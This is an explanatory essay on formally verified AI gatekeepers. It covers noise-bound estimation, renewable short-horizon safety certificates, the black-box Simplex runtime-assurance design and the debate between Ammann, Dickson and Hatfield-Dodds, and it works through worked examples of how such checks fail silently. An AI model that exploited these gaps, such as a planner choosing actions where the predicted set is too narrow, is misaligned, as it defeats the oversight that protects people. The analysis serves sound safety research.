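Suppose an engineer wants to know how far the water level falls in an hour for each metre she opens the gate. No water is flowing in, and her measurement of the fall is accurate to within 2 cm. With the gate open 1 m, she measures a fall of 11 cm, so the true figure is between 9 and 13 cm per metre. With the gate open 2 m, she measures 19 cm, which puts it between 8.5 and 10.5. Only values from 9 to 10.5 cm per metre fit both measurements. If the effect is proportional to the opening, a 3 m opening will lower the water by between 27 and 31.5 cm,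 and a gatekeeper concerned about floods should count on only 27 cm.

The result depends heavily on the noise bound. If the engineer had assumed a bound of 1 cm, only one value, 10 cm per metre, would fit both measurements. She would then predict a fall of exactly 30 cm, even though the true fall could be 27.6 cm, and she could not tell from her data that the bound was wrong. With a bound of 0.5 cm, no value would fit, so she would at least know that something was wrong.

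In *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy*, Lauricella and Fagiano (2020) estimate the noise bound from the data. They write that most earlier work took this bound as known. Their procedure starts with a guess that is too low and fits predictions over longer and longer horizons. In a stable system, the effect of the starting state fades, so the error that remains at long horizons shows how much noise the guess left out. The procedure then adds that amount to the guess.

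They prove that the estimate converges to the true bound from below as the amount of data grows. An estimate from a limited record is therefore likely to be too small, which is dangerous in the gate example. A careful engineer would add a margin, but she cannot determine from the same data how large it should be.

Lauricella and Fagiano use these estimates to derive limits on prediction error that hold over an infinite horizon, and they try the method on data from an autonomous glider. The limits require the system to be linear and stable, and the noise and inputs to be bounded. They also require the data to eventually cover every kind of behaviour that matters. A reservoir's data may not meet this last requirement, because the records may contain no major flood and a landslide may cause waves larger than any the gauge has recorded.

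### When the truth leaves the set

Suppose each step has a probability η that the true state falls outside the predicted set. The guarantee then holds for T steps with probability at least (1 − η)^T, which decays as T grows, just as the bound based on δ does.

The advantage of a cautious model is that η can be much smaller than δ. The engineer can reduce η just by widening the set, whereas reducing δ requires more accurate probability estimates. Suppose the hourly prediction error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A range of ±3 cm around the prediction misses the true value in 0.27% of hours, so it has a 93% chance of missing at least once in 1,000 hours. Widening the range to ±6 cm reduces that chance to about two in a million.

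These figures assume that the errors stay normally distributed far from the average and are independent from hour to hour. A missing variable violates the second assumption, as with the machine whose part broke after 99 correct predictions. A planner could also find a rare action for which the set is too narrow and choose it repeatedly.

The formula is too pessimistic in other ways, since it counts every miss as a failure. If the level leaves the predicted range but stays below the limit, no harm follows, and a new gauge reading updates the range to include the true level again.

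### The dispute over open domains

Whether a model can be both sound and useful depends on the domain. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He maintains a widely used software-testing library and supports formal verification as one safety method among several.

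His main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for machines that synthesise DNA. As he describes it, the machines would have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He points out that biologists don't even know what all human DNA does, and that such a proof would be far beyond current science.

Omohundro replies in a comment under Ammann's post that they proposed something simpler, in which a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences and the machine would refuse to make any others. The machine's designers would have to prove that an AI could not bypass the list, which is a problem of software and hardware rather than biology. The proof would not cover the board's judgement about which sequences are safe.

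Hatfield-Dodds also commented on the post, calling it "risible" to claim that "non-vacuous" sound overapproximations (ones narrow enough to prove something useful) are feasible. He also complains that advocates argue the approach is feasible by restricting it to well-understood, closed domains, which exclude natural language, but argue it is important by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees.

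The first of two arguments for optimism in Ammann's post is that a model can often ignore small-scale detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, and the hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball. Adding three springs to the simulation approximated this well enough for the robot to beat most humans. But Ammann acknowledges that this model has no certified error bound, so the robot is evidence that a simple model can be useful, not that it can be sound.

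Ammann's example about viruses comes closer to a sound model. She argues that scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body, by checking that none of its proteins can interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. Because the check is cautious, it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. She says the wider defence system she builds on this idea is beyond current capabilities.

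Her second argument is that AI can help people write models. An assistant could suggest changes to a model or point out surprising consequences that reveal a gap, while human experts review the result. She also cites rapid progress in automated theorem proving, where success rates on one benchmark had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. That progress is in proofs, though, and Dickson argues that many of the hardest problems arise earlier, in modelling and specification. Even a perfect theorem prover would not detect that the reservoir model leaves out the river bank. An assistant that looks for gaps might, but a single remaining gap can still cause failure, as it did for the planners whose code-based world models lacked one mode.

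Ammann's strongest evidence comes from software. She cites seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, though she notes that such work has taken a lot of labour. Dickson points out that a similar guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only its onboard software, not the physical landing.

Ammann accepts much of this limit herself. She thinks the approach best suits domains that scientists understand well and that are not dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds is more sceptical and also dismisses the claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties.

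A model that is both sound and useful seems hardest to build for systems that include people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them. This may work for a power grid, where an engineer can limit how much electricity each customer draws. It is much harder for an agent that sends emails. The recipient might ignore a message, forward it or act on it rashly, and if any of these could cause harm, a gatekeeper with a sound model would have to block the message. To allow it, someone would have to justify leaving the harmful response out of the set.

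One commenter under Ammann's post suggests limiting how much information an AI can send, assuming that a short enough message cannot manipulate anyone. The commenter admits that nobody knows what a safe limit would be. Neither side of the exchange cites a model of human behaviour that is both sound and narrow enough to use. Hatfield-Dodds writes that he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing his bet.

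## Do short verified periods add up to a long guarantee?

A guarantee can cover less time than the system runs if a verifier can keep renewing it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it for another period. At the reservoir, each certificate might cover 24 hours of releases, so the verifier would have to predict the water level only a day ahead. A shorter prediction is easier to verify and leaves less time for errors to grow.

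Shutting a system down is not always safe. A self-driving car still needs its controller while it is moving, and a reservoir keeps filling even if nobody controls its gates. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore call for a trusted backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their sketch of a self-driving car, the backup has to satisfy only a small core of safety rules, and its world model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

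Each certificate also depends on an assumption about the starting state, for example that the model's water level is within 2 cm of the true level. For 365 daily certificates to cover a year, each one must show that the water stays safe that day and that the next day's starting assumption will hold. If every certificate does this, the guarantee extends to any number of periods, just as the proof about the water tank covers any number of decisions.

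### Error carried from one period to the next

Suppose an AI steers a tunnelling machine past a gas main. The machine must stay less than 1.0 m from its planned route. The AI keeps the machine's *estimated* position on the route, so the true distance from the route equals the error in the estimate.

During each shift, the estimate drifts by up to 0.3 m. After the shift, a surveyor corrects it by measuring from a marker on the tunnel wall, then places a new marker further along. The error in each new marker's position can be up to 0.02 m larger than the error in the last one's. The certificate for each shift assumes that the surveyor's measurement was exact.

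| Shifts completed | Error carried over | Largest error in next shift | Largest error according to certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| 10 | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 0.30 m |
| 20 | 0.40 m | 0.70 m | 0.30 m |
| 35 | 0.70 m | 1.00 m | 0.30 m |
| 50 | 1.00 m | 1.30 m | 0.30 m |

If the marker errors are all in the same direction, the certificates are no longer valid after 35 shifts. They still pass with 0.7 m to spare because none of them includes the error in the markers. Random marker errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 m would typically add up to only about 0.12 m by then.

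A valid certificate would start from the accumulated marker error. The verifier would then block the thirty-sixth shift until a surveyor had measured the machine's position from a fixed point outside the tunnel. If the surveyor did this after every 20 shifts, the error would never exceed 0.68 m.

A small leftover error is harmless if later measurements can remove it. Suppose the surveyor measures from the fixed point after every shift, but each correction removes only fourteen-fifteenths of the total error. The first correction also leaves 0.02 m. Each later correction reduces the leftover error along with the new drift, so the error carried into the next shift never exceeds about 0.021 m, and the certificates need only a slightly larger allowance.

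With full re-grounding, no state error carries over, and only the risk of harm in each shift adds up. If that risk is at most one in 100,000 per shift, whatever happened in earlier shifts, the risk over 1,000 shifts is at most 1%. Shorter shifts wouldn't necessarily reduce this total. If each action has a fixed chance of causing harm, halving the length of a shift halves its risk but doubles the number of shifts.

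### Keeping a way back to safety

An unverified controller can act for as little as one step at a time if the system can always return to safety. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design called black-box Simplex, in which an advanced, unverified controller normally runs the system and a more conservative baseline controller can take over. The gatekeeper checks only that the next few states, over at least two time steps, are recoverable, meaning that the baseline controller could still bring the system to safety. If the advanced controller would take the system out of the recoverable region in two steps, the baseline controller takes over at the next step.

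This description relies on a baseline controller that engineers trust. The original design does not. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, allow both controllers to be faulty and rely on a stored backup plan instead. Each step works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and then tries to bring the system to safety.
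3. A decision module uses the world model to check the plan from the current state. The plan passes only if the system stays safe throughout and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever.
4. A plan that passes replaces the stored one. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next step.

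Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the controllers propose, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. After the system carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe to follow from the new state. The module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has one.

The check therefore covers only one command from the advanced controller, but it covers the backup plan's effects forever. It doesn't require predicting what the advanced controller will do later, which would be hard if that controller is a complex AI, but it still requires long predictions of how the world will respond to the backup plan.

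Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. In a test with three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other without the decision module. With it, all three stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500 feet. A test with 15 aircraft also met the requirement, by half a foot.

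These tests show that the design can tolerate bad controllers. They provide little evidence about whether it can tolerate a bad world model, because the decision module checked plans with the same model that simulated the aircraft. A separate study of seven simulated robots used uncertain starting positions and velocities. The range of possible positions widened along each plan because the stored commands did not respond to new readings. A plan that takes a long time to reach safety is therefore harder to approve.

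### When the backup no longer works

A recoverability check must correctly identify the states from which the backup can succeed. Suppose a storm can add 30 cm of water an hour to the reservoir for ten hours, and the fully open gates can remove 25 cm an hour. The water would rise 50 cm, so any level at least 50 cm below the flood limit is recoverable.

Suppose driftwood gradually blocks the gates until they can remove only 20 cm an hour. The same storm would then raise the water by 100 cm. A gatekeeper that still requires a margin of only 50 cm would approve levels from which the backup can't prevent a flood. Even exact gauge readings might not reveal the problem, because ordinary releases never need the gates' full capacity. To test the backup, the engineers would have to open the gates fully from time to time, which would waste water.

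The AI's own work can also make a backup unsafe. Suppose the backup for an office agent restores a copy of the company's files from Monday morning. Restoring that copy on Monday afternoon would undo a few mistakes, but by Friday it would also delete four days of other people's work.

A plan that is safe forever in the model may be safe only for a limited time in practice. In the F-16 tests, each aircraft started with a plan to fly in circles forever. The state variables that Mehmood and colleagues list cover the aircraft's motion, engine thrust and controllers, but not its fuel, which would eventually run out. They suggest circling to give people time to intervene, which is more realistic than treating it as permanently safe.

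### Effects that arrive after the period ends

Some actions cause harm only after their certificate has expired. Suppose an AI decides each week how much waste water a factory discharges. Each week's discharge permanently raises the level of a pollutant in a drinking well by 0.02 mg per litre, but the pollutant takes 50 weeks to seep through the ground. The level must stay below 1.0 mg per litre.

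A certificate that covers only the coming week's water quality would pass every week for nearly two years. After 50 weeks the well is still clean, but the ground already holds enough pollutant to bring the well to the limit. If the AI keeps discharging until the well reaches the limit in week 100, the pollutant level will keep rising to 2.0 mg per litre even if the discharges stop that day.

The verifier can avoid this by approving one week of discharges at a time while predicting their effects for at least 50 weeks. A recoverability check would do the same, because it tests whether any plan could still keep the well below the limit. But the verifier then needs an accurate 50-week prediction of how the pollutant moves, so short periods help only if sensors can detect the pollutant underground while someone can still remove it.

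Other actions have immediate effects that no backup can undo, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. Engineers can sometimes postpone the irreversible part. A mail system could hold each message for an hour, and a file system could keep deleted folders for 30 days. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. For actions that engineers can't postpone, the gatekeeper has to rely entirely on its prediction.

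### How long should a period be?

Ammann describes a trade-off between how quickly the verifier must approve the next period and how much easier a shorter period is to verify. The best length depends on the costs. Suppose each renewal at the reservoir costs C, including the measurement, the computation and the electricity lost during the interruption. Each centimetre of safety margin costs a per hour, because the AI has to keep the water lower. If a period of τ hours needs a margin of m(τ), the hourly cost is

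C/τ + a·m(τ).

With C = 100, a = 1 and 1 cm of new error an hour, the margin is τ cm when L = 1. A ten-hour period then has the lowest cost, 20 an hour. If existing errors also grow by 10% an hour, the lowest-cost period is about seven hours.

The difference is larger for larger values of C. If C rises to 10,000, the optimal period is 100 hours with L = 1 but only about 28 hours with L = 1.1. An unstable system therefore needs fairly frequent renewals even when C is high.

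Verification also takes time, during which the measurement gets older. If the verifier needs three hours, a ten-hour certificate has to allow for the error that builds up over 13 hours, and a one-hour certificate has to allow for the error that builds up over four.

Mehmood and colleagues report that their simulation ran each F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, with a new decision every two seconds. At that speed, a computer that simulated 15 aircraft one after another could look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. Simulating them in parallel would let it look further ahead. If the check still took too long, the aircraft would follow the stored plan, so in the model, slow verification would make them more cautious but not unsafe.

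Frequent renewals can add risk. Suppose one renewal in 100 fails because a reading is late, each failure triggers a switch to the backup, and each switch has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident. Every scheduled renewal then adds a one in a million risk of an accident. Over a year, hourly renewals would add a risk of about 0.9%, compared with about 0.005% for weekly ones.

### The dispute over short horizons

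Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the best achievable guarantees will be about rough approximations of an AI's behaviour "over short periods of time".

Dickson's argument depends on how hard long predictions are. He claims that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need detailed starting data. He notes that a multi-year project at Google mapped only about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

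Ammann replies that even guarantees over fairly short horizons "could go a long way". She points to renewable deployment and black-box Simplex as ways to use them, and concludes that being limited to short horizons would not make the approach much less useful.

For vehicles, the two positions are closer than they seem. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* predicts that formal verification will help make self-driving cars and drones safer by producing real-time proofs about their approximate world models, which is much like using a gatekeeper with a short horizon. Dickson denies only that such proofs could guarantee a car will never crash. Ammann's reply makes a convincing case that short-horizon verification is useful here, because a car gets new observations continuously and can usually stop within seconds.

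The reply is weaker for harms that develop slowly or are irreversible. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot's answer, which the recipient might post online, put in a political speech or email to anyone. Renewing the chatbot's certificate every minute would not take back an answer already given. Ammann's check for viruses does avoid the long prediction, because if an infection cannot start, nobody has to predict its course.

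Dickson also argues that any proof about a physical machine would require intensive, continuous inspections to confirm that the machine still matches the proof. He presents this as a limitation, and the inspections would be expensive. But renewable certificates already require regular new evidence, so inspection is part of each renewal.

The dispute is hard to settle without a working example. In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware". Another commenter replied that the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues was less than a year old, and that projects funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and others should serve as tests.

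### Safeguarded AI in 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to test a gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA (2025) later stopped a planned machine-learning phase, explaining that it expected many of the necessary capabilities to appear soon anyway. It moved the phase's £18 million to tools for modelling and verification.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, makes cybersecurity its initial focus in the revised thesis of May 2026, with physical systems to follow as the tools mature. These systems may include a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. The thesis reports no demonstration of such a system for any length of time. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

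The thesis cites an earlier success from HACMS, a US defence research programme. Verified software components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that verified software can resist attack, but HACMS did not test whether a world model stays accurate over a long sequence of actions.

Ammann directs a £59 million programme that is accepting proposals in autumn 2026 for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will attack each verified system. The programme is also spending £22 million on eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

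Proofs about software can cover runs of any length, because the code determines what the program does at every step as long as the hardware works. So these projects will probably reveal little about how errors build up in models of rivers or power grids. Testing that would require a gatekeeper to control a physical system through many renewals while someone independently measured the system's true state. The trial would also have to last long enough, since a 30-shift trial in the tunnel would have ended with every certificate passing and no accident.
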